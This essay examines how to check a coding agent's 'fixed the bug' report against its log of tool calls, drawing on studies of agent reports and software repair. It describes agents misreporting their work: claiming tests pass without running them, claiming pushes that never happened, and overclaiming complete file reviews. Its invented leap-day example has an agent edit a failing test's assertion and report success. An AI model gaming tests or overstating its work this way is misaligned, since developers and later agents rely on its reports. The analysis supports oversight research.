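# Checking an AI agent's claim that it "fixed the bug" against the log of what it did

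## An agent's report and the log behind it

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits some of them, runs commands and ends with a written message. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are widely used examples.

The *report* is the agent's written account of its work, meant for a person or another agent. After a repair, it often contains a sentence like "Fixed the bug". The *log* records, in order, the commands the agent ran, their output, and the edits it made to files. Anyone who wants to know whether the bug is gone can compare the report with the log. Invented steps are easy to catch because they are missing from the log, but the claim is harder to check when the agent took every step it reported, since the bug may still be there.

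### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text, so it needs another program to operate tools for it, such as tools that run shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system), edit files or search the web. Developers call this program a harness or scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and model interact in Codex. The harness first sends the model a long text containing its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model, which can use the new information in its next reply. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model replies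 with a message and requests no more tool calls.

Nothing in that loop compares the closing message with the earlier outputs. The model writes the report as it writes everything else, by continuing the text it has received. On a long job, that text may not contain every step, because both Codex and Claude Code replace the earlier history with a shorter version when it nears the limit of what the model can take in at once. The model may then be reporting on its first hour of work from a summary.

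Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again to verify the change. The model chooses these steps as it goes, so the second test run is typical but not guaranteed.

The log records every tool call. For a shell call, Codex records the tool's name, the command, the folder to run it in and an identifying number, then stores the output in a second record with the same number. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study of aids for supervising agents, treats a tool call and its matching result as one unit of evidence, which is what "log entry" means here. An entry for a command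 contains the command and its output, usually with a code for success or failure. An entry for an edit contains the file name and the changed text.

The log is useful as a check because the harness records it as the calls happen. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) stress in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the agent writes its plan and its report, but not the log. The model still chooses the commands, however, and so determines which facts the log contains. If no command touched the part of the program that matters, even an accurate log will contain nothing about it.

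### Tests, exit codes and commits

Most of the evidence in these logs comes from tests. A *test* is a small piece of code that runs part of the software on a chosen input and checks the result. The check is an *assertion*, a condition that must hold for the test to pass. For example, if the function `parse` turns text into dates, the line `assert parse("2024-02-29") == date(2024, 2, 29)` checks that it turns "2024-02-29" into 29 February 2024. If the function returns a different date or crashes, the test fails.

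A project's tests together form its *test suite*. A program called a test runner executes them and prints how many passed and how many failed. Like every command, it also returns a number to the operating system when it finishes, called its *exit code*. By convention 0 means success, so a test runner normally returns 0 if all the tests it ran passed and some other number if any failed. Agents and automated systems rely on the exit code because they can act on it without interpreting the printed output.

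A *reproduction test* fails while a bug is present and should pass once the bug is fixed. A *regression test* covers behaviour that worked before the change and should still work afterwards. If the date function crashes on 29 February, a test that feeds it that date is a reproduction test, and a test that feeds it 14 March is a regression test. The label depends on the bug, not on how the test looks. Developers commonly leave a reproduction test in the suite after the repair, where it serves as a regression test for later changes.

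A *diff* lists the lines that differ between two versions of the code, usually with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. A *commit* is a snapshot of the project, saved with an identifier and a short description in a version control system, nearly always Git. To *push* is to copy commits to another machine, typically a shared server where colleagues can fetch them.

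In a real log, a tool call that bears on whether a bug is gone may sit among dozens that only helped the agent find its way around the code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, with about 2 million tool calls, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their agents' logs. More than 45% of the calls are shell commands, mostly for handling files and Git, followed by reads, edits and text searches. It also links sessions to the resulting commits and marks which lines were written by a human and which by the agent.

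### Action claims and outcome claims

"I ran the tests" and "The bug is fixed" can appear together in a report but need quite different checks. The first is an *action claim*, which is about something the agent did, and the second is an *outcome claim*, which is about the software's current condition.

For an action claim, a reader can look for the tool call that performed the action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a sample of claims by hand, including one that the agent had posted a review comment on a pull request (a proposed change open for discussion). The log contained a single command that posts such a comment, which confirmed the claim. An outcome claim has no tool call of its own, so the reader has to find an action that verified the outcome and then judge how much that action verified. Sometimes the log contains no such action. Another report in the sample claimed "All tests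 pass", but in the twelve steps of its log the agent only read files and searched the text of the tests, without ever starting a test runner.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted 20,641 claims from agents' closing messages in real sessions. They classed 62.7% as action claims, 32.0% as outcome claims, and 5.3% as denials, such as "I did not modify the config". These shares are approximate because a language model did the sorting. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe outcome claims as the ones a reader most needs to check and the hardest to confirm directly from a log.

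"Fixed the bug" is an outcome claim, even though it has the same grammar as an action claim like "Edited the file". It is true only if the software now behaves differently. An agent that edited the right file but left the bug in place has not fixed it.

### Why people and later agents rely on the report

In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured, the median log held 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Part of that gap is inevitable, since a report that mentioned every action would be about as long as the log. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched the agent's actions as it worked. Afterwards they often skimmed its summary of changes and took passing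 tests as proof that the code was correct. One of them said that test results were easier to review than the code. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, titled after a participant's remark, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers use an agent and found that their attention fell once it began to carry out its plan. Reviewing the agent's actions doesn't solve the problem by itself. In the three user studies behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed long lists of actions felt overwhelmed and missed errors, and summaries of the steps could hide the errors.

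These samples are small. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at one company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks, for which skipping the log carries little risk. Some developers are stricter, and one reported to Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read and approved every line. Users in the SWE-chat sessions also push back after roughly 46% of their prompts, though a person can complain about a broken result without opening the log. But in 41% of those sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and Baumann and colleagues saw that share rise from under 20% to over 50% within eight months. This trend favours reliance on the report, because someone who wrote none of the code has little knowledge of their own to check the report against.

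Other agents often see only the report. Claude Code can pass part of a job to a subagent, a second agent with a separate working memory, and it did so in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat. The main agent doesn't see the subagent's tool calls; according to Anthropic, it gets back only a summary. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent resuming a job in a new session also depends on records of the earlier work. A mistaken claim in one report can therefore become a starting assumption for the next piece of work. Of the 435 reports sampled in the paper, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

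In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to an agent's work. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of such episodes fell. The count leaves out misreports that nobody noticed. It is also not fully independent of the other figures, because the sessions studied by Yang and colleagues and by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich came from SWE-chat, as did more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public projects, and the numbers may differ for companies' private code.

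### The leap-day log

An invented example will serve from here on. A project contains a date parser, a function that turns text into dates, in a file named `dates.py`. Its tests are in `test_dates.py`. The parser crashes on 29 February, and a user asks a coding agent to fix it. The suite already has a reproduction test for the crash, and this is the one test that fails at the start. The log has seven entries:

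| Entry | What the agent did | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran the test suite | 211 tests pass, 1 fails |
| 2 | Edited `dates.py` | The changed lines |
| 3 | Ran the test suite | 1 test still fails |
| 4 | Edited `test_dates.py` | A change to the failing assertion |
| 5 | Ran the test suite | 212 tests pass, exit code 0 |
| 6 | Edited `dates.py` again | The changed lines |
| 7 | Committed and pushed | A new commit, now on the shared server |

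The agent then writes its report: "Fixed the leap-day bug. All 212 tests pass." As evidence it cites entries 2, 5 and 7.

All three citations match the log. The agent edited the parser in entry 2, the test run in entry 5 finished with 212 passes and an exit code of 0, and the commit in entry 7 reached the server. But these entries record actions, while both sentences of the report are outcome claims, so the reader still has to judge whether the log shows that the leap-day bug is fixed.

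## What the claim "fixed the bug" asserts

Before anyone can check "Fixed the leap-day bug" against the log, they need to know what would make the sentence true. A reader can take at least five statements from it:

1. The tried case works: the reported failure no longer occurs on the input, and under the conditions, that someone tried after the change.
2. The whole bug is gone: the software behaves as required on every input and under every condition that the bug report covers. (The bug report is the user's description of the problem, not the agent's account of its work.)
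3. The change did it: take the agent's change out, leave everything else alone, and the failure returns.
4. Nothing else broke: everything that worked before the change still works.
5. The user has it: the *delivered version*, meaning the exact state of the code that the user receives, merges or runs, contains the change.

Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, give a mathematical form to part of this list. They treat a program as a function from inputs to outputs, and a bug as the violation of some condition φ that the output should satisfy. Write P for the program with the bug and Q for the repaired one. The inputs that trigger the bug form the set

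B = { i : P(i) violates φ }

The *coverage* of a fix is the part of B on which Q satisfies φ. The tried case works if Q satisfies φ on the one failing input that somebody knew about, and the whole bug is gone if Q satisfies φ on all of B. Gu and colleagues also define the *disruption* of a fix as the set of inputs outside B on which Q's output differs from that of an imaginary program that is always right. (Testers call whatever decides the right result an *oracle*.) An ideal fix has full coverage and no disruption. Read literally, disruption includes inputs that P already got wrong for unrelated reasons, so "nothing else broke" should mean only that there are no inputs that P handled correctly and Q does not.

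### How the statements come apart

Suppose the user's bug report reads "the parser crashes on 29 February" and the reproduction test uses 29 February 2024. The agent rewrites the parser's leap-year rule to accept every year divisible by 4 except those divisible by 100. The test date now works, but 29 February 2000 still crashes, because years divisible by 400 are leap years. *Automated Bug Neighborhood Analysis for Identifying Incomplete Bug Fixes* (Kim, Sinha and colleagues, 2010) calls a fix incomplete when a related manifestation of the bug remains. But a parser that handles every leap day also handles the one in the test, provided the test runs the same code under conditions the bug report covers.

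Now suppose the agent gets the leap-year rule right but drops the check that rejects 29 February in ordinary years. "2023-02-29" used to produce a clear error message, and now the parser returns 1 March. The change fixes every leap day but causes a regression. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, describe sequences in which a commit repairs one regression and introduces another, whose repair may cause a further one. If the agent instead only corrects a comment in `dates.py`, nothing breaks, but the crash remains.

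The crash can also stop for a reason unrelated to the agent's edit. Suppose the agent fetches the latest shared code while it works, and that code includes a colleague's repair of the parser. The agent's own edit changes only the wording of an error message. The parser now handles every leap day and the user has the agent's edit, but that edit fixed nothing. Removing it would show this, because the crash would not return. This removal test is slightly too strict, though. If the agent and the colleague had each written a sufficient repair, removing either one alone would not bring back the crash, so neither would count as a fix.

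Even a correct fix can fail to be delivered. The agent may repair the parser in its working folder but leave `dates.py` out of the commit. Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened*, surveyed 358 Microsoft employees in August 2009 and heard of fixes that disappeared when someone merged two branches of the code. Testers also reopened bugs because the build they were testing did not yet contain the fix. A list of testers' observations on the DevelopSense website includes the case of a fix that reaches new installations but not existing ones.

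The first two fixes for one real bug failed in two of these ways. Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, lacked support for a fallback method that should run when a program calls a method that doesn't exist. The first fix left out one kind of call, and the programmer admitted in a code comment to having no idea what to do about it. The second handled that call but failed the regression tests. The third passed. Gu and colleagues report that the three fixes were made over three months and that the final patch was less than 100 lines.

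### Hard cases

An *exception* is a signal that a program raises when it can't carry on normally. If no code catches the signal, the program crashes. The quickest way to stop the leap-day crash is to catch the exception and ignore it, so that the parser returns nothing for 29 February. This fix has full coverage if φ is only "does not crash", but none if φ is "returns the right date". The bug report mentions only a crash, but "returns the right date" is the fairer condition, because hardly anyone who reports a crashing date parser would be content with a missing date.

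In other cases, catching an exception can be the right repair. For *The Design Space of Bug Fixes and How Developers Navigate It* (2015), Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues interviewed 40 Microsoft engineers, each about a bug they had recently worked on. One engineer's software crashed when a user deleted a file. The file was gone, so the program had no correct content to return. The engineer caught the exception and then had to decide whether to notify the user.

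Developers also eliminate bugs by removing features. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed the interviews with a survey of 324 Microsoft engineers and 37 developers elsewhere, and about three quarters of each group had at some point removed a feature to fix a bug. Disabling date import would end the leap-day crash, but it would also stop the import of every other date. A product owner might still prefer that to a crash. The accurate report would then be "disabled date import", because someone who read only "fixed" would not know about the choice to remove the feature.

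Workarounds are harder to classify. Some count as fixes, because none of the five statements requires a repair where the original mistake was made. One engineer's program displayed disk sizes that were far too large, because its lowest layer reported kilobytes and the display expected megabytes. The engineer corrected the figure in a higher layer because changing the lower layer's interface was discouraged. If every size now appears correctly, the bug is fixed. Another engineer had a job that occasionally ended in an error. The engineer never found out why and resubmitted the job when it failed, which usually worked. This made the bug less of a nuisance but didn't fix it.

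UNSW's *If You Didn't Fix It, It Ain't Fixed*, a page from a university course, says that a bug isn't fixed unless one understands what the fix does and why it works. This rule excludes the resubmitted job and any other repair whose author can't explain it. It is good advice about when to believe in a fix, but too strong as a definition, because a change that nobody understands may still work.

Understanding a bug matters most when the failure is intermittent. If a parser crashes in one run out of ten, a single run will succeed nine times in ten with the bug still there, so one success is weak evidence of a fix. Gu and colleagues' definitions don't cover such bugs unless timing and similar conditions count as part of the input. One of the Microsoft employees in Zimmermann and colleagues' survey had seen a timing bug disappear because something else changed the timing, and UNSW warns that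 code added for debugging can have the same effect. An engineer in the later interviews had two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) that interfered with each other. One option was to make the first thread wait a few seconds, until the second had probably finished, which would make the failure rarer but still possible.

A patch can also correctly fix a different bug from the one reported. Another respondent described a team that hears about a problem from a customer, finds and fixes something similar in house, and then learns that the customer's problem was different. Likewise, an agent that looks for the leap-day crash but instead corrects the parser's rejection of lower-case month names has fixed a bug, but not the one it was looking for. The distinction is less clear for memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Teams may fix several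 leaks in the same component, and each repair is genuine, but testers keep reopening the bug report because the component still leaks.

Sometimes the bug report doesn't settle what the software should do. "The importer breaks at the end of February" might refer only to leap days, or it might also cover nonexistent dates such as 29 February 2023, which an importer could either reject or turn into 1 March. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng et al., 2026) cites an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues used to test coding systems. In 10% of them, the description left out necessary information, such as an exact name or string. Expert judgement doesn't reliably fill such gaps. In another study the paper cites, five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. Some of the disagreement probably arose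 because unfamiliar code is hard to read, but the reviewers also had no access to the projects' unwritten requirements. If a patch satisfies one reasonable reading of a bug report and not another, "fixed" is neither true nor false until someone chooses between them, though the agent can at least say which reading it chose.

### Which reading a reader may assume

Programmers often mean something narrow by "fixed". According to Gu and colleagues, they usually rerun the program on the input that failed and, if no error appears, often move on, believing the bug is gone. One Microsoft employee wanted to make a narrow meaning official, so that "once a checkin [commit] has been made for a bug, that bug is done" and any lingering problem goes into a new bug report. A narrow reading can also be defended on principle. Nobody can run a parser on every input under every condition, so if "fixed" covered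 all of them, a careful developer could almost never use the word. On this argument, readers know this and should take the claim to cover less than every case.

I think this argument confuses what a sentence means with how sure a speaker must be before saying it.

When an agent says it "fixed the bug" in how a program handles leap days, the claim can be about every leap day, even if the agent has tested only one. In the same way, "The shop opens on Sundays" is about every Sunday, even if the speaker has only read the sign on the door.

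People also act on the wider meaning. A developer who merges the change needs the crash not to recur in 2028, and gains little from knowing that one date in 2024 works. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), a work on how teams manage bug reports, lists *Stable Closed State* as a recommended practice, meaning that a bug should stay closed once a team closes it. The agent is also answering a request. The user asked it to stop the crash on 29 February, not to make one test pass, so a plain "fixed" means that the agent did what the user asked.

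Philosophers of language often separate what a sentence asserts from what it only suggests by adding a "but" clause and checking for a contradiction. This test helps sort the five statements. "I fixed the leap-day bug, but the parser still crashes on 29 February 2028" contradicts itself, and so does "I fixed it, but my change had nothing to do with it". "I fixed it, but I broke the check for ordinary years" and "I fixed it, but I haven't pushed it yet" are both coherent. So "fixed the bug" asserts that the whole bug is gone and that the change is the reason. It only suggests that nothing else broke and that the user has the change.

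A reader may still rely on both suggestions if the agent mentions no exception, because the agent is writing to someone who is about to use the code. Gu and colleagues go further and call any fix that introduces new bugs a bad fix. Wu and colleagues recommend recording separately whether the reported failure is gone and whether existing behaviour still works. This suits a reader with a log better, because different tests check each result. Project maintainers may want more than these two results, and they reject some patches that pass every test.

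### How often human developers are wrong

Long before coding agents existed, developers were closing bugs they had not fixed. Bug trackers, the databases where teams keep bug reports, offer one measure of this because they record when someone reopens a closed bug. *Revisiting reopened bugs in open source software systems* (Tagra, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers 25,376 reopened bugs and 388,404 that stayed closed, from 589 projects in the Apache foundation's tracker, so about 6% had been reopened at least once.

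That is not the rate of failed fixes. Tagra and colleagues read 370 of the reopened reports, drawn from 47 of the larger projects, and sorted them by cause:

| Reason for reopening | Share of 370 |
|---|---|
| Faulty patch | 41% |
| Trouble integrating the patch, such as failing builds or tests | 13% |
| Bookkeeping, such as correcting a version number | 24% |
| Wrong assessment, such as "cannot reproduce" | 14% |
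| No stated reason | 7% |

Patch and integration problems together account for a little over half, or roughly 3% of closed bugs. This figure is approximate because some closed bugs were duplicates or reports that nobody could reproduce, which no one had claimed to fix.

Gu and colleagues found similar figures in older records, which ran to July 2009. Between 4% and 7.25% of all bugs in Ant, AspectJ and Rhino had been reopened, and bad fixes caused 66% to 80% of those reopenings, or about 3% to 5% of all bugs. Their better-known figure of 9% is for a database of 31,201 Apache bugs and includes 830 duplicate reports of bugs with bad fixes. Without the duplicates, it falls to about 6%. Zimmermann and colleagues had the records for Windows Vista and Windows 7 but kept the reopening rates confidential.

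Some failed fixes also go unrecorded in trackers, since somebody has to notice the failure and reopen the old report instead of filing a new one. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) summarises earlier research on Mozilla, NetBeans, WebKit and two Eclipse projects, in which incomplete fixes and reopened bugs overlapped only partly. Studying the fixes themselves reveals higher failure rates. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs that surfaced after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system, and found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, such as threads interfering with each other, the share was 39%. In 27% of the incorrect fixes, the developer had never worked on the affected files.

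Operating systems are difficult software, and bugs that survive until release are probably harder than most, so fixes to a simple date parser should fail less often than one time in five. These rates can't be compared directly with the 37% of agents' reports in which Yang, He and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim, because a report with one wrong detail counts even if the fix was correct. Failed fixes also take time to show up. When a patch or its integration was at fault, the median time from closing to reopening in Tagra and colleagues' sample was a day and a half, and an agent's log usually ends well before that.

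## When a log entails, supports or contradicts a claim

A log L, together with stated background assumptions B, *entails* a claim C if C is true in every possible situation where L and B are true. According to the philosopher John Pollock in *Defeasible Reasoning*, this means that someone weighing a deductive argument can't rationally deny the conclusion without also denying a premise.

Much depends on the assumptions. In entry 5 of the leap-day log, a test run ends with 212 passes and exit code 0. Even the modest claim "212 tests passed in that run" follows only if the test runner counted correctly and the harness stored its output unchanged. A claim about the state of the software needs more. B then usually includes these assumptions:

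- The tools report truthfully.
- The assertions in the tests demand the right results.
- Running the same code again under the same conditions gives the same result.
- The agent's machine matches the user's in every respect that affects the result, such as the language version, the installed libraries and the time zone.
- The code that the agent tested is the delivered version.

Any of these can be false. The leap-day log contradicts the last one, because the agent edited `dates.py` again in entry 6, after the final test run.

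B must not include the disputed claim. If B includes "a patch that passes the tests is correct", every passing run entails a fix, so the check can't catch a wrong patch that passes the tests. B must also be consistent with the log. Suppose B includes the assumption that a test always gives the same result on the same code, but the log contains a test that passed and then failed with no edit in between. No situation fits both, so under the definition L and B entail every claim, including false ones. Dropping the assumption from B fixes this.

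### Three verdicts

A claim is established if L and B entail it, contradicted if they entail that it is false, and undetermined otherwise. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls the same three verdicts "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable". "Supported" can mislead because Zhao requires records that cover every relevant action and show that each one complied, which is far more than some evidence in favour. "Undetermined" is safer than "undecidable", which in computer science describes problems that no program can solve in general.

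Zhao calls a claim *auditable* only if the records are obtainable and four things are fixed before the verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. Zhao illustrates the method, but doesn't test it, with an invented firm that says "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. The auditable version covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, and the policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the complete approval log had no approval, which is enough to contradict the claim about March. For another, the firm had lost the approval log for the hour in question, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable" because the approval may have existed.

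The same form suits the claim "Fixed the leap-day bug", although Zhao writes about agents' conduct, not software. The policy could be that the parser returns the right date for 29 February in every leap year from 1 to 9999. The scope would be the commit from entry 7, running on a stated version of Python, and the records would be the harness's log and the repository. Under a strict decision rule, a wrong result for one leap day contradicts the claim, and only evidence that covers every leap day in that range establishes it. Setting the rule early matters because a reader who has already seen 212 passes could choose whichever meaning of "fixed" those passes satisfy.

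*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to agents that mark their own work as verified. The mark counts as backed only if the agent ran a relevant check on the code it delivered, after its last change to the source. An AI assistant reviewed 252 logs and could tell whether the mark was backed in 250 of them. The other two came from the same task for Sphinx, a tool that builds documentation. In both, a link checker had exited with a nonzero code. That could have meant a failure, or that the checker had correctly caught a deliberately broken link, and the output didn't show which.

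An error during a test run can also leave the verdict open. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, records a check as "unknown" when the run crashes before it reaches the test. In one case, an agent repairing pytest, a Python test runner, accidentally deleted the return value of a neighbouring function that pytest needs in order to start. All four checks then crashed at startup. The crashes showed that something was wrong with the patch, but not whether the reported bug remained. When Gao restored the return value, the checks ran and the one for the reported bug failed.

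A missing entry can contradict a claim about an action if the log is complete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a report that claimed "Pushed changes to remote", although the agent had only looked at its changes with two Git commands and never ran `git push`. If nothing else on the machine pushes commits, the log contradicts the report. For the report that claimed "All tests pass" when no test runner had started, the missing run contradicts "I ran the tests" but leaves it undetermined whether the tests pass, because they might well pass if someone ran them.

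*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a protocol for messages between agents, makes a similar distinction. A claim is "failed" if it is malformed or the evidence contradicts it, and "unproven" if the evidence is missing or shows less than the agent claimed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own word is never "proven".

### A claim that logs can largely settle

The claim "I read every file" is nearly ideal for checking against a log, because the number of files is limited and every read leaves its output in the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built the benchmark OverclaimBench around such claims. They gave 12 models five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files in each job could fit into the model's context at once. A program then searched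 the tool outputs for lines from each file.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, at least one file never appeared in the outputs. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report: the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues deliberately chose demanding jobs, so the rates for short everyday tasks may be lower.

Even the claim "I read every file" needs a definition of reading. OverclaimBench counts a file as touched once the agent has seen a single line that occurs in no other file. About 32% of runs touched every file, but only 19.3% covered every such line. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. An agent that saw one such line in each file could make the claim without the benchmark counting it as an overclaim, though few users would agree that it had read the files. The benchmark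 also relies on a language model to judge whether a report claims a complete review, because a program can't look that up in the log.

A log is less conclusive about what the agent noticed. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files and checked which ones agents reported. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the lines needed to recognise them had appeared in the tool outputs, and 1.8% otherwise. So even after seeing all the evidence, agents failed to report about one defect in six. If an agent says "I read every file and there are no security problems", the log can settle the action claim that it read every file, but not the outcome claim that there are no problems.

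### The argument from finitely many runs

"Fixed the bug" covers far more cases than a log usually contains. There is a short argument that test runs alone can't entail it:

1. The claim concerns every input, under every condition, that the bug report covers. Call this set D.
2. The log records finitely many runs, which cover only a part T of D.
3. For any program Q that behaves correctly on all of D, there is another program Q′ that gives the same results on T and fails somewhere else in D.
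4. Q and Q′ produce the same recorded runs, but the claim is true of Q and false of Q′.

The claim could therefore be false despite the recorded runs, so they don't entail it. Zhao proves a general version of this inference. Suppose two possible histories leave the same records, but a claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule that uses only those records must give the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so a rule that never errs must return "undecidable".

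One Q′ for the leap-day bug returns the right date if the year is 2024 and crashes on every other leap day. An honest programmer wouldn't write that, but ordinary mistakes, such as forgetting the rule for years divisible by 400, have the same effect.

Gao found a real pair of this kind in patches for Django, a Python framework for building websites. Programs often hold written text and send it in batches, and calling `flush` sends it immediately. In one Django class that wraps an output stream, calling `flush` had no effect. A patch by the model Devstral made `flush` work. A patch by another model, Qwen, left `flush` broken but made every write flush the underlying stream. The project's test writes some text, calls `flush`, writes again and then checks only that the underlying stream was flushed at some point. The original code fails this test and both patches pass.

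Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the call to `flush`, and Qwen's patch failed. Nobody could have used the original test results to tell the patches apart, because, in Gao's words, "equal inputs require equal decisions". Qwen's patch also broke a case that used to work, in which the underlying output object accepts text but has no `flush`.

The argument resembles a problem in runtime verification, the study of how to check a system while it runs. A monitor has seen only the beginning of what may be an endless run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses a logic with three answers: "true" if every continuation of the observed run satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. A monitor can confirm "a good state eventually occurs" as soon as one occurs. It can refute "a bad state never occurs" as soon as a bad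 state occurs, but it can't confirm that claim from any finite run. Likewise, one crash on a leap day establishes that the parser has a leap-day bug, but no finite log without a crash establishes that the parser never crashes on a leap day.

### Narrow claims, small domains and program text

The argument doesn't apply to narrow claims. If the tool output is accurate, the log entails "The reproduction test passed in entry 5", which concerns a single run. It also entails "At that point, the parser returned the right date for 29 February 2024", provided that the test's assertion still required that date. Agents could usefully make more claims like these, but each is weaker than "fixed the bug".

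Some domains are also small enough to test completely, in which case step 2 is false. There are 2,424 leap days between the years 1 and 9999, and a computer can try them all in less than a second. If the log contained a passing run of that test on the delivered version, it would entail that the parser handles every leap day in that range, as long as the parser's result depends only on the date it receives. Gao tested a known bug in zstd, a compression library, where the equivalent condition fails. Decoding the same empty piece of data requested four bytes of memory the first time and none after a warm-up, so a test that tried every input after a warm-up would have missed the bug.

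Most functions have far too many inputs to test every one. A function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take roughly 10²² years.

A more serious objection is that a log contains edits as well as test runs. The edits and the repository's starting state together determine the exact text of the program. Q and Q′ have different texts, so the full evidence rules one of them out even though their test results agree. If B also includes the rules of the programming language and the relevant facts about the machine, then B and the full evidence together determine the program's behaviour on every input.

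This objection is correct, and it limits what the finite-runs argument can show. Test results alone don't entail that the bug is gone, but the program text might. In the strict sense of the definition, L and B now entail one of two things, that the bug is gone or that it isn't, just as the rules of arithmetic determine the answer to a long multiplication before anyone works it out. But the reader's verdict remains undetermined until someone supplies a proof that leads from the program's text to the claim. A reader may be able to check a three-line leap-year rule by eye, but larger repairs need a formal proof that a computer can check.

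### Proving that a patch is correct

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *SWE-PROOF* for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, they used AI agents to write a *specification*, a formal statement of what the changed code must do. In the leap-day case, it might require the parser to return the matching date for 29 February in every year divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100. A proof shows that an implementation meets the specification on every input the specification allows, and a program called a verifier checks the proof.

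Proving facts about every function that the changed code calls would take too long, so Ma and colleagues summarised many of the unchanged functions with *axioms*, statements assumed without proof. They also required the old, buggy code to fail verification, in order to reject any specification too weak to exclude the bug.

The resulting guarantee has three boundaries that no proof crosses:

- **From the user's intent to the specification.** People describe bugs in ordinary language, and no proof can show that a formal statement captures what they meant. In an issue for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the user proposed capping a threshold at one. The project's own fix sets it to infinity, which the issue never mentions.
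- **From the axioms to the unchanged functions.** Ma and colleagues tested each axiom by running the real function on random and selected inputs. An axiom could still be false on an input that nobody tried.
- **From the verified implementation to the Python patch.** Each verifier checks code in its own language or a restricted form of Python, so the verified code and the patch are different texts. For the official fixes, Ma and colleagues compared the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs and had language models look for differences.

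Two of these boundaries therefore depend partly on a finite number of runs. The proof covers every input within the formal model, but much of the evidence that the model matches the real code comes from testing.

A correct specification helped considerably on this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models, resolved 85.0% of the issues unaided, as measured by tests it couldn't see. With a correct specification and a verifier, it resolved 95.1% on average across three verifiers. Part of the gain came from learning where to make the change, since naming the right functions and files was enough to reach 88.2%. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with much larger changes, there was no such gain, and the model resolved between 55.8% and 59.9% with a supplied specification and 61.2% without one.

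Users who report bugs rarely supply a formal specification, so the agent would have to write one. When Opus 4.8 did this on SWE-bench Verified, the share of issues it resolved stayed within about one percentage point of what it was before. In a separate exercise that asked only for specifications, an average of 56% passed an audit by three language-model judges. Those that failed usually described part of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest.

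In one of the failures, the agent had a valid proof but an inadequate fix. A visitor to a Django site could crash the server by entering an enormous year in a date field. The agent made the code catch the error and wrote a specification that distinguished only between accepted and rejected dates. The verifier accepted the proof. The agent also ran the field's existing tests and confirmed that the enormous year no longer caused a crash. But the hidden tests required the code to return the text "0-0-0" for such a year, which the form would then reject as invalid, and the agent's code returned text containing the enormous year. The specification put no condition on the returned text, so the proof was valid for the wrong patch as well as the right one. The agent had printed the wrong text before finishing and taken it as a sign of success. In the same run of 500 issues, 69 attempts had a verified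 implementation but a patch that failed the hidden tests.

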